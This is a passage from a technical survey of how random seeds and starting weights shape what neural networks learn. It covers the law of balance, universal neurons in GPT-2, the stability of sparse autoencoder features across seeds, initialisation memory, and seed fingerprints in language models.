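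*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) derived the continuous-time version and named it the law of balance. With η = 0.01, *C* = 1 and *B* = 10, the difference takes about 100,000 steps to fall from 3 to 1.1. Doubling the learning rate cuts this to 25,000 steps, while doubling the batch size raises it to 200,000. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 would need 5,000 steps at the original learning rate.

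The noise on each weight is proportional to the size of the other, so the smaller weight gets the larger random changes. Random changes increase a weight's average square, so the smaller weight tends to catch up. Other kinds of noise can have the opposite effect. When Ziyin and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise of equal strength directly to both weights, the difference drifted further and further from its starting value.

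Gradient noise also has no effect if the network fits every example exactly, because *g* is then zero in every batch. Ziyin and colleagues avoid this by adding random errors to the labels. They found that training a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons made the overall sizes of the two layers' weights nearly equal. When *u* and *v* are lists of weights rather than single numbers, the law balances the noise in their gradients, which needn't make the overall sizes of *u* and *v* exactly equal.

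The law applies to each neuron separately and covers only how the neuron's strength is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights, not which features share it. The next layer can undo two kinds of change to a ReLU layer, reordering its neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, but only rescaling can happen gradually. Noise can therefore remove an imbalance between incoming and outgoing weights without affecting the network's output, but no such symmetry lets it gradually move half of the "car" feature from one neuron to another.

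### Matching layers without matching neurons

Linear networks have more freedom, so noise can erase more of their starting weights. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that noise can make the hidden layers of separately trained networks perfectly aligned. Two layers are perfectly aligned if the dot product between the representations of any two inputs is the same in both layers, up to a constant factor that is the same for all pairs.

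The theorem covers stacks of trainable weight matrices with no activation functions, placed between two fixed invertible matrices. Every layer must be at least as wide as the rank of the function to be learned, which is the number of independent output directions it uses. The labels must be a linear function of the inputs plus random errors that are independent of the inputs and vary in every output direction. Both networks must have reached a global minimum of the loss plus a small multiple of the squared length of the per-example gradient, averaged over examples. This extra term approximates the effect of finite steps and random batches, and the proof takes the limit as the learning rate goes to zero.

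Under these conditions, every hidden layer of one network aligns with every hidden layer of the other. The networks can differ in depth, width and starting weights, and can even receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

Without noise, alignment would be very unlikely. Multiplying one layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse leaves the output unchanged but usually changes the dot products between hidden representations. Gradient flow preserves *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂ − *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ for neighbouring layers, the matrix version of *u*² − *v*², so the hidden geometry depends on the starting weights. Noise determines the solution through the gradient-length term, which is smallest at only one geometry.

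The proof describes the minimum but doesn't show that stochastic gradient descent reaches it. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) provides some experimental evidence that it does, reporting that two deep linear networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers. Ordinary networks align much less closely. Ziyin and Chuang cite a value of around 0.2 for real models, where 1 is perfect alignment.

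They also list several things that break the result, including gradient flow, weight decay, and differences in the information in each network's data. Weight decay erases the imbalance in the *uv* model, but it breaks the result in their example because the networks receive differently transformed inputs. If the inputs were identical, two networks of equal depth in the same example would still match after weight decay, up to a rotation, whatever their seeds.

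A rotation doesn't change dot products, so the theorem is about the geometry of whole layers and doesn't extend to single neurons. Suppose "dog" and "car" each have their own neuron in one layer, while a rotation has spread both over two neurons in another. The two layers would still be perfectly aligned. In ReLU networks, the neuron axes matter, and multiplying by an arbitrary matrix and its inverse changes the output, so the proof doesn't cover them.

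The seed can still matter despite noise, even for whole layers. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) points out that noisy runs from different seeds can settle into different long-run states.

### Large steps and sparse activity

Gradient noise may also influence which inputs activate a neuron. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, trained networks with large steps and then reduced the step size. While the steps were large, the weights bounced between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the loss stopped falling. The noise stayed strong because it grows with the loss.

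They explain its effect with a diagonal linear network, which computes Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with one copy of the *uv* model for each input. Noise proportional to a weight's size tends to shrink it. For example, a weight that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends up at 99% of its original size. The gradient restores the products needed to fit the data, while the others decay to zero. In an experiment with 200 inputs, only 20 of which mattered, longer periods of large steps left fewer non-zero products and gave lower test error. Large steps without random batches generally didn't find the sparsest solution.

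Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured that noise in ReLU networks favours neurons that are active on few examples. They tested this in DenseNet image classifiers by measuring the average fraction of a layer's activations that were both non-zero and distinct, counting highly correlated activations as one. In the last block, this fraction was typically 50% to 60% with small steps and 10% to 20% with large ones. This is good evidence that large steps simplify a layer's activity, but the fraction can fall because fewer neurons fire or because more of them duplicate each other. It doesn't show how many features a neuron represents, and neither do the activity levels that Bricken and colleagues measured.

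With small steps, the early and middle layers of another type of image classifier, the ResNet, stayed very close to their random starting weights. Small steps can therefore preserve random mixtures of features, much as large starting weights do. More recent experiments by Das and colleagues, also on ResNets, are consistent with this, since the scale of the starting weights had less effect on final accuracy when steps were larger or batches smaller.

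More gradient noise would not necessarily separate two features that share a neuron by chance. Once "dog" and "aeroplane" have settled on one neuron with opposite signs in Lecomte's autoencoder, the gradient is zero on each example separately, so small batches add no noise. If the two features sometimes appeared together, those examples would produce errors and the gradient would keep fluctuating, but neither the law of balance nor the sparsity conjecture predicts whether this noise would separate the features.

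## Comparisons of neurons across networks trained from different seeds

Researchers can look for effects of chance even without a full list of a real network's features. They train the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the seed, and compare the neurons. Patterns that recur in every run probably come from the shared data, architecture or training settings, while those that appear in only one run may be due to chance.

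### Finding a neuron's counterpart

The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so researchers first have to work out which neurons correspond. They usually feed the same inputs to both networks, record every neuron's output and calculate the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other. A correlation of 1 means that the two outputs rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. If all features are independent, equally common and equally strong, the correlations look like this:

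| Neuron in the first network responds to | Closest neuron in the second responds to | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | dog | 1.00 |
| dog, aeroplane | dog, aeroplane | 1.00 |
| dog, aeroplane | dog | 0.71 |
| dog, aeroplane | dog, violin | 0.50 |
| dog | dog and three other features | 0.50 |

A mixed neuron whose second feature changes between runs has a cross-network correlation of 0.5. A neuron that responds only to dogs has the same correlation if the other network mixes dogs with three other features. The correlation alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases.

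Several methods turn the correlations into matches. One-to-one matching uses each neuron at most once and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total correlation. This works well for networks that differ mainly in the order of their neurons, but poorly when one network has near-copies of a neuron. If one network has a single neuron for commas and the other has three, two of the three are left without a partner. Many-to-one matching avoids this by pairing every neuron with its most correlated counterpart, even if several neurons share the same one.

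Many-to-many matching compares groups of neurons, so it can detect that two networks both represent "dog" and "aeroplane" even if the first has a neuron for each and the second spreads both concepts across the same two neurons. In an extreme case, Godfrey and colleagues joined two image classifiers and allowed free mixing at the join, which treats the whole layer as one group.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), the first large study of this kind, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues compared image classifiers using both one-to-one and many-to-many matching. Some features appeared reliably in several networks, while others did not. Groups of neurons in different networks often covered the same subspace (all the points that a small set of directions can reach), but the individual neurons pointed in different directions within it.

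### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the idea to language models. They used five copies of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium, each trained from a different seed, and recorded the neurons' outputs on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron *i* in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The score is

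ϱᵢ = average over the other four models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ),

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron *j* of the other model. The second term is the rotated baseline. To calculate it, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the outputs of each layer in the other model by a random matrix, which replaces its neurons with random mixtures of them. They then looked for the best match among the mixtures. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, the mixtures would match about as well as the neurons and the score would be close to zero.

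"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" classed a neuron as universal if its "excess correlation" score was above 0.5, and acknowledged that there was no principled reason for this threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, but 4.16% in GPT2-small.

How well each neuron could be matched varied little across the other copies. For the average GPT2-medium neuron, the best correlation in the most similar copy was only 0.049 higher than in the least similar one. Which features share a neuron could still be random. If "dog" shares a neuron with a different feature in every run, the best correlation could be about 0.5 each time.

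The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. The most common type responded to one word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens starting with it. Others responded to a comma in the previous position, to negation or to places in Canada. The universal neurons' values before the activation function were mostly negative with occasional large positive ones, as expected of neurons that each detect a single rare feature.

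The values of the other neurons usually followed a roughly Gaussian distribution. A neuron that adds up many unrelated features would produce this shape, but so would one that has kept a nearly random direction from the start of training. The published analysis doesn't include a count of the features on these neurons, so it doesn't show how many of them mix unrelated features or whether the mixtures change with the seed.

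A high score also doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found many apparent duplicates among the universal neurons, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. Very few of these had nearly identical weights. One suggested explanation is that duplicates respond alike to a common feature but also respond to different sets of rarer ones.

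Responding to an additional rare feature would barely change a neuron's correlation with its counterpart in another network. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to dogs, which appear in 1% of inputs, and violins, which appear in 0.01%. Its correlation with a neuron that responds only to dogs is 0.995. Chance could therefore determine which rare features a universal neuron carries without affecting whether it counts as universal.

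### How the baseline changes the count

GPT2-medium has nearly three times as many neurons as GPT2-small, but a much smaller share of them are universal. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universality may decline with size, but leave the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds. Pythia-160M complicates this explanation because it has as many neurons as GPT2-small, yet its universal share is close to GPT2-medium's.

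The difference could also come from the baseline. The score falls if a neuron's real counterparts match it less well, but it also falls if random mixtures match it better. How well they match depends on how many independent directions the layer's activity covers. Suppose the activity varies equally in all of these directions and the neuron to be matched is itself a combination of them. The best match among the mixtures would then have roughly these correlations:

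| Independent directions | 36,864 mixtures (GPT2-small) | 98,304 mixtures (GPT2-medium) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The score depends heavily on the number of directions and hardly at all on the number of neurons. A neuron whose correlation with its real counterparts is 0.7 would score 0.57 with 1,000 directions and count as universal, but with 100 directions it would score about 0.3 and not count. A lower share of universal neurons in one model is therefore weak evidence of less universality unless the correlations before subtraction are also lower.

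Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that a similar correction can reverse a trend. They examined a measure of whole-layer similarity that earlier researchers had adjusted for the similarity expected by chance. In one family of language models, similarity rose with model size before the adjustment (a trend of 0.68) and fell after it (−0.85). The chance level in this case came from pairing inputs at random rather than from rotating axes, but it also depended on the number of directions in the layers. It had an especially large effect because the score was the maximum over many pairs of layers, just as the score for GPT-2 neurons is the maximum over many candidates.

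Random mixtures of neurons can also gain an advantage from rotation that has nothing to do with features. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares the original axes of language models with rotated ones, partly by matching both to small regions of the human brain in recordings of people reading. In late layers of GPT-2 XL, all neurons respond with the same sign to one shared direction. Random mixtures can respond to it with either sign, so they can match brain regions whose activity rises or falls with the shared signal. With signed correlations, this effect nearly removed the original axes' advantage on one set of recordings. The main analysis ignores the sign, so it is not affected.

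Ignoring the sign when pairing neurons across seeds would be right for Lecomte's autoencoder, where a neuron with +1 for "dog" and −1 for "aeroplane" is equivalent to one with the signs reversed. In GPT-2, it could pair neurons that aren't equivalent, because the activation function treats positive and negative values differently.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test at three points in the training of five GPT2-small models, using 5 million tokens. They compared one model with each of the other four and counted universal neurons separately for each pair. The average percentages were:

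| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons depends far more on the threshold than on the stage of training. Most of the increase came before the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training, so the measurements show that universal neurons appear early but not exactly when. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one measurement were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers three to five were less stable. Some neurons may have stopped counting as universal because their scores slipped from just above 0.5 to below it.

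Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of chosen neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed them substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing the others reportedly had little effect. This is hard to believe if all the others were removed at once, because it would mean that about 94% of these neurons are nearly dispensable. It would be less surprising if the researchers removed only as many non-universal neurons as universal ones.

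Even if removing universal neurons does more damage than removing other neurons, universality might not be the reason. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so removing one would probably do more damage whether or not other models had a counterpart. A better test would compare them with control neurons that have equally large weights.

### Dictionaries that differ by seed

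Researchers have run the same kind of comparison on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose dictionary entries are directions initialised at random. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same activations can differ substantially.

These experiments vary the dictionary's random seed and keep the model fixed. If a dictionary entry appears with one seed but not another, that isn't evidence that the model would have developed differently from other starting weights.

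In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an SAE's starting weights especially well. They trained 96 SAEs, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, presented in the same order. Two entries matched if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. For each entry in one dictionary, they measured the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a match.

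On average, an entry recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few entries were close to that average. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% in at most 5%. One-to-one and many-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched entries.

The design of the SAE mattered much more. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each entry. On the same layer of the same model, Gerasimov and colleagues found:

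| Type of SAE | Active entries per input | Variation explained | Rarely matched entries | Nearly always matched entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

Since GPT-2 was identical throughout, these differences come entirely from the SAEs. Longer training didn't remove the disagreement: the share of rarely matched entries in the main setup levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

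The rarely matched entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing them did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable entries, even when four times as many were removed.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions covered by the rarely matched entries in one dictionary accounted well for the rarely matched entries in the others. These entries were therefore not simply noise, because their subspace recurred even though the individual entries did not. The subspace was fairly large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable entries. Part of that gap may exist because there were far fewer rarely matched entries, and a smaller set of random directions also tends to cover a space less evenly.

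An artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, showed how this could happen. SAEs trained from different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. Each entry for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring, because many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this mechanism may not explain every rarely matched entry in GPT-2.

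Dictionary entries for common features should recur more reliably than those for rare ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a nearly optimal dictionary contains every feature that is sufficiently common relative to the total frequency of the features that don't fit in the dictionary. The theorem doesn't guarantee that rarer features are included, so different dictionaries may include different ones or merge them.

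One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. Around 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary tested, up to 131,072 features. When dictionaries of equal size were trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of features matched. For principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, the figure was usually close to zero and never above 15%. More common features were more likely to match.

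The choice of similarity measure can change how closely the results from different seeds appear to agree. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), two methods score 0.83 and 0.87 on one measure of agreement across seeds, but 0.46 and 0.82 on another. Entries that point in similar directions may still affect the model differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing how the model's output changes when each of two matched entries is removed. In the image model DINOv2, more pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

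Using SAEs to study the effect of a network's seed requires varying the SAE's seed as well. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies small networks that solve equations from physics, and trains three SAEs for each equation and network seed. Matched dictionary entries from SAEs trained on the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Equally poor agreement between dictionaries from two different networks could therefore be due to the SAEs alone.

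A comparison across models has to use activity instead of directions, because each model's activation space has its own axes. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 entries from two text models this way, and found about 11,000 pairs of entries with a correlation of at least 0.7. The models differ in much more than their seeds, so two runs of the same model could agree more closely than this.

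### Similar layers with different neurons

Two layers can be very similar as wholes even if few of their neurons match. A common measure of whole-layer similarity is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, it takes the average activation away from every activation and fills a table *K* with the dot products between the results for every pair of inputs. It then compares the two tables:

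CKA = ⟨*K*₁, *K*₂⟩ / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*K*₂‖)

The numerator of CKA multiplies the two tables of dot products entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator adjusts for the tables' overall size. Rotating a layer leaves all the dot products unchanged, so CKA can't detect it. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each responding to a different independent feature of equal strength. After a random rotation, CKA between the old and new layers is exactly 1, but the best match for a typical neuron has a correlation of only about 0.1.

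A few high-variance directions can also dominate CKA. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has 99 others with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to those in the other layer. With enough inputs, their CKA is 0.99.

Another approach is to list the inputs that each network places closest to a given input and measure how much the lists overlap. This measure can disagree with CKA on the same pair of networks. Shi, Han and colleagues point out that stretching some distances more than others, while preserving their order, leaves every input's nearest neighbours the same but can lower CKA. Neither measure depends on which features share a neuron.

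Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a small language model from four seeds and mapped tokens according to how strongly each of its 16 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier tokens) helped or hindered their prediction. The same kinds of token, such as numbers and the beginnings of words, tended to occupy the same parts of the map in all four runs, with some differences. However, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the main run. The model also had no layers of hidden neurons, so the comparison can't show which features share a neuron.

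Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT2-medium. In all five copies, neurons that make particular words more likely became increasingly common in the second half of the network, but neurons that suppress words outnumbered them near the end. The proportions barely changed with the seed, even though only about 1% of individual neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies.

### Neurons without a counterpart

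A neuron without a counterpart in another network does not necessarily mix unrelated features. The other network may not have learned its feature, as sometimes happened in the reordering networks of Chughtai and colleagues, or may represent the feature on several neurons, as in the last row of the first table in this section. In the second case, a pure dog neuron has no good match because the neurons in the other network are mixed.

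People can also mistake a single feature for several. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a neuron always form one concept, and the neuron is polysemantic only relative to human concepts. This claim is too strong when features are independent in the process that generates the data, because a neuron can then combine two unrelated features whatever people call them. In real text or images, though, an unmatched neuron that looks mixed may respond to a single pattern that has no name.

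A mixed neuron can count as universal because the training data lead to the same mixture in every run, with chance playing little part. To attribute a mixture to chance, researchers have to identify the features on the neuron and find where each one is represented in the other runs.

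## Measurements of how long the effects of the seed last

Researchers can measure how long the seed's effects last by changing something at the start of training and checking how much it still matters later. This is more direct than comparing finished networks, which doesn't show when the differences arose or whether longer training would have removed them. Most of these studies measure a network's outputs, such as its accuracy or the text it generates, and some compare whole layers. Very few track which features share a neuron, apart from experiments on small networks with known features.

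### The scale of the starting weights

Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights in ResNet image classifiers and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. They drew each weight from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ divided by the square root of the neuron's number of inputs, and tried 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5. They define initialisation memory as the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across these values. If the gap is zero, the scale no longer affects average accuracy by the end of training.

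The main experiment trained 6,250 nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds for each combination. Each network made 300 passes through the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.001. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and batches of 128, the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale of starting weights, but their test accuracy fell from about 85% at the smallest scale to about 59% at the largest.

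With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points at the same batch size and 1.6 points with batches of 16. Under SGD, networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger ones, but under Adam the final weights were similar in size regardless of their starting size.

These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's total input to a standard size. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 25 therefore leaves its output unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Since the weight vector is also 25 times longer, one SGD step turns it through an angle 625 times smaller. Adam compensates for the smaller gradient, so the angle of its steps is only 25 times smaller. This probably explains much of the difference. With a low learning rate and large starting weights, SGD leaves the weights close to their random directions, much as lazy training does.

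### Forgetting time

Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes through the data is a poor guide to how quickly this effect disappears. Their alternative comes from the *uv* model, in which small-batch noise, L2 regularisation (a penalty on squared weights) and adaptive optimisers such as Adam each change the starting imbalance at a different rate. Adding up these rates over all training steps gives three measures of progress:

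- (1/*B*) Σ η² for SGD with learning rate η and batch size *B*
- λ Σ η for L2 regularisation of strength λ
- Σ η for adaptive optimisers

In this account, forgetting takes roughly as long as the relevant sum takes to reach 1, or a few times that long. With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the sum for SGD reaches 1 after 128 million steps, or about 410,000 passes through the 40,000 training images. With L2 regularisation of strength 0.01, it takes 320 passes, and with Adam about three. The theory doesn't supply the exact constants, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

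The results for plain SGD fit this account fairly well. The sums in this table ignore the gradual reduction of the learning rate during the 300-pass runs:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | Sum for SGD | Accuracy gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
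| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

Training almost 17 times longer at the low learning rate made practically no difference. Smaller batches help because each step is noisier and each pass contains more steps. For a fixed number of passes, halving the batch size quadruples the sum.

L2 regularisation had a similar threshold. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, a strength of 0.001 (a sum of 0.94) left a gap of 17.4 points, while a strength of 0.005 (a sum of 4.7) reduced the gap to less than one point. In the *uv* model, these sums would leave about 15% and less than 0.01% of the initial imbalance, respectively.

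Das and colleagues also measured how strongly validation accuracy depended on σ after each pass. Under plain SGD this dependence hardly changed during training, while under Adam it fell by a factor of 10 to 100. When they plotted the dependence against the sums instead of the number of passes, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided. They describe the sums as a way to organise the results, because they have proved the formulas only for much simpler networks.

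The effect disappeared under a standard training recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. With batches of 128, networks from the smallest and largest scales both averaged 94.2% accuracy, the highest in the study. Results for very deep networks were harder to interpret. At low learning rates, a 110-layer ResNet had a smaller accuracy gap than the nine-layer one, but it often failed to fit even the training images when its starting weights were large.

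These experiments test the scale of the starting weights rather than the particular values a seed produces, and the measure averages over seeds. Seeds had little effect on accuracy. With plain SGD and batches of 16, validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points across seeds, while it differed by about 23 points between the smallest and largest scales. But two networks with equal accuracy can group features differently, so a standard recipe can remove the effect of scale on accuracy without removing the effect of the seed on which features share a neuron.

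### Preferences of untrained transformers

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for a trace of the particular random weights in the predictions of untrained language models. They gave each model sequences of random tokens and recorded which token it predicted as most likely to come next. A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token after 10% of the longest sequences, whereas an unbiased model would spread its predictions fairly evenly over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With another seed, the most common prediction was a different token, which came up 6% of the time.

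The preference comes partly from the activation function. When two unrelated inputs pass through a wide layer of ReLU neurons with random weights, the neurons' totals before the ReLU are centred on zero, and the two lists of totals are almost at right angles. After the ReLU, every output is zero or positive, so the two lists point partly in the same direction. If the totals have variance 1, the average output is 1/√(2π) and the average squared output is ½. The cosine of the angle between the lists is the square of the average divided by the average square, which is 1/π, or about 0.32.

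The next set of random weights turns this shared part into a direction that depends on the seed. Attention in an untrained model then strengthens it by roughly averaging over the earlier tokens, which preserves what they share and cancels much of the rest. After one averaging over *T* tokens, the cosine between two sequences rises from 1/π to *T*/(*T* + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The final layer's output then tends to point in a similar direction whatever the input, and the tokens whose output weights lie closest to that direction get higher probabilities.

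Li and colleagues' results vary a great deal, although they describe the preference as robust across architectures. In a small LLaMA-2-style model, the favourite token came up only six to nine times in 10,000 sequences. One likely reason is that LLaMA models multiply two random sums in each hidden neuron, and one of them is negative about half the time, so most of the shared positive part cancels.

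To find out whether training erases such biases, they trained a transformer from seed 42 for one pass through OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They selected the 50 coordinates of the final hidden layer with the highest average values before training. They then compared each coordinate's values on 10,000 random sequences before training with its values on the same sequences at later checkpoints. As a baseline, they compared the untrained seed-42 model with models trained from seed 123 in the same way.

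The correlations with the model's own starting pattern were weak, but their average stayed above the baseline throughout training. The ranges for the two seeds overlapped, so a single coordinate was often not enough to identify the model's seed.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar measurement on a model from seed 123, with an average correlation of only about 0.006 between the token preferences before and during training. The correlation settled at this level instead of continuing to fall towards zero, but it accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation. With 10,000 sequences, chance alone typically produces a correlation of 0.007 to 0.01 for a single token, so the effect is detectable only as an average over many tokens. Averaging over 50 independent tokens would reduce the chance error to about 0.001.

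These measurements concern a model's outputs and the coordinates of its final layer. Those coordinates aren't neurons in the sense used here, because no activation function acts on them separately. The results show that some influence of the random weights survives, but they don't show that it affects how features are grouped.

### Recognising a model by its seed

Tong and colleagues used this trace to test whether one model descends from another. Their test gives both models the same random inputs and finds the outputs or final-layer coordinates that have unusually low averages in both. It then checks whether the two models' values for these rise and fall together more than two tables of random numbers would.

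Four small LLaMA-style models were trained from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order. Each trained model matched its own starting weights so strongly that the probability of such a match by chance was below 1%. None of the four mismatched pairs tested passed this threshold. Because the data order was the same, the difference must come from the starting weights. This is good evidence that the starting weights leave a trace after 10 billion tokens, although four seeds are a small sample.

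The test also linked Llama-2-7B to a descendant trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. This is only weak evidence about the original random weights, since both models share all of Llama-2's own training. The later training may have preserved a pattern that this shared training created.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) followed models for much longer and found that their differences faded. They trained models with a billion weights and varied the initialisation and the data order separately. They then trained a classifier to recognise which of three models had written a text, which guessing would get right 33.3% of the time. Once the models had been trained on 100 billion tokens, the classifier was right 46.1% of the time when they differed in both initialisation and data order, and 39.9% when they differed only in initialisation.

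Much of the difference was in how often the models used particular words. A simpler classifier, which only counted pieces of words, scored 44.5% and 38.0% in the same two cases. When Suzuki and colleagues extended training from 100 billion to a trillion tokens and tested six checkpoints, the models became harder to tell apart, whether they differed in initialisation or in data order. They attribute this to models becoming more alike when exposed to the same data. A falling learning rate may also have contributed, because it reduces the random fluctuations in the weights at each checkpoint.

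The differences in text could fade even if the fingerprint lasts. The fingerprint test uses an earlier version of the model and combines thousands of responses to meaningless input, so it can detect a trace far too weak to affect ordinary writing. In the published version of their paper, Tong and colleagues describe the biases as weak. Both methods could miss a lasting effect on which features share a neuron.

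### Equal loss but different generalisation

Seeds can have large effects that don't show up in the training loss or ordinary outputs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in initialisation and data order. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to infer the cities' relative positions from these statements.

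The next stage was fine-tuning, or further training on a new task. The models had to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions combined cities from both regions, and an answer was correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The models' losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing would score 0.06. Models that had never seen a statement linking the two regions reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, which 62 of the 278 models achieved. Differences in the initial training loss accounted for 17% of the variation in scores.

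Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each with different fine-tuning seeds, and the original training seed accounted for 74% of the variation in scores. They also fine-tuned 266 models from the point where each first reached a particular loss, which for some was about a third of the way through training. These scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the finished models, so a model's score after fine-tuning was largely settled before its initial training ended.

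### Crossing ten initialisations with ten data orders

To separate the effects of initialisation and data order, Yang and Park trained a model for every combination of the initialisations and data orders from ten seeds. This produced 100 models, 90 of them with new combinations.

The initialisation of a successful seed generally did not do well with other data orders, which suggests that the starting weights did not decide the outcome. Across the ten seeds, an initialisation's score with its original data order had a correlation of −0.12 with its average score under the nine other orders. The corresponding correlation for data orders was 0.02. The best seed originally scored 0.41, but its initialisation averaged only 0.15 with other orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initialisations. The best new combination scored 0.36, while the two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and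 0.25.

Changing either half of a seed seems to have much the same effect as drawing a new seed. Three of the ten original seeds scored at least 0.30, but only 2% of the new combinations did, compared with 5% of all 278 models. About 16% of the new combinations scored above 0.205, compared with 22% of the 278 models.

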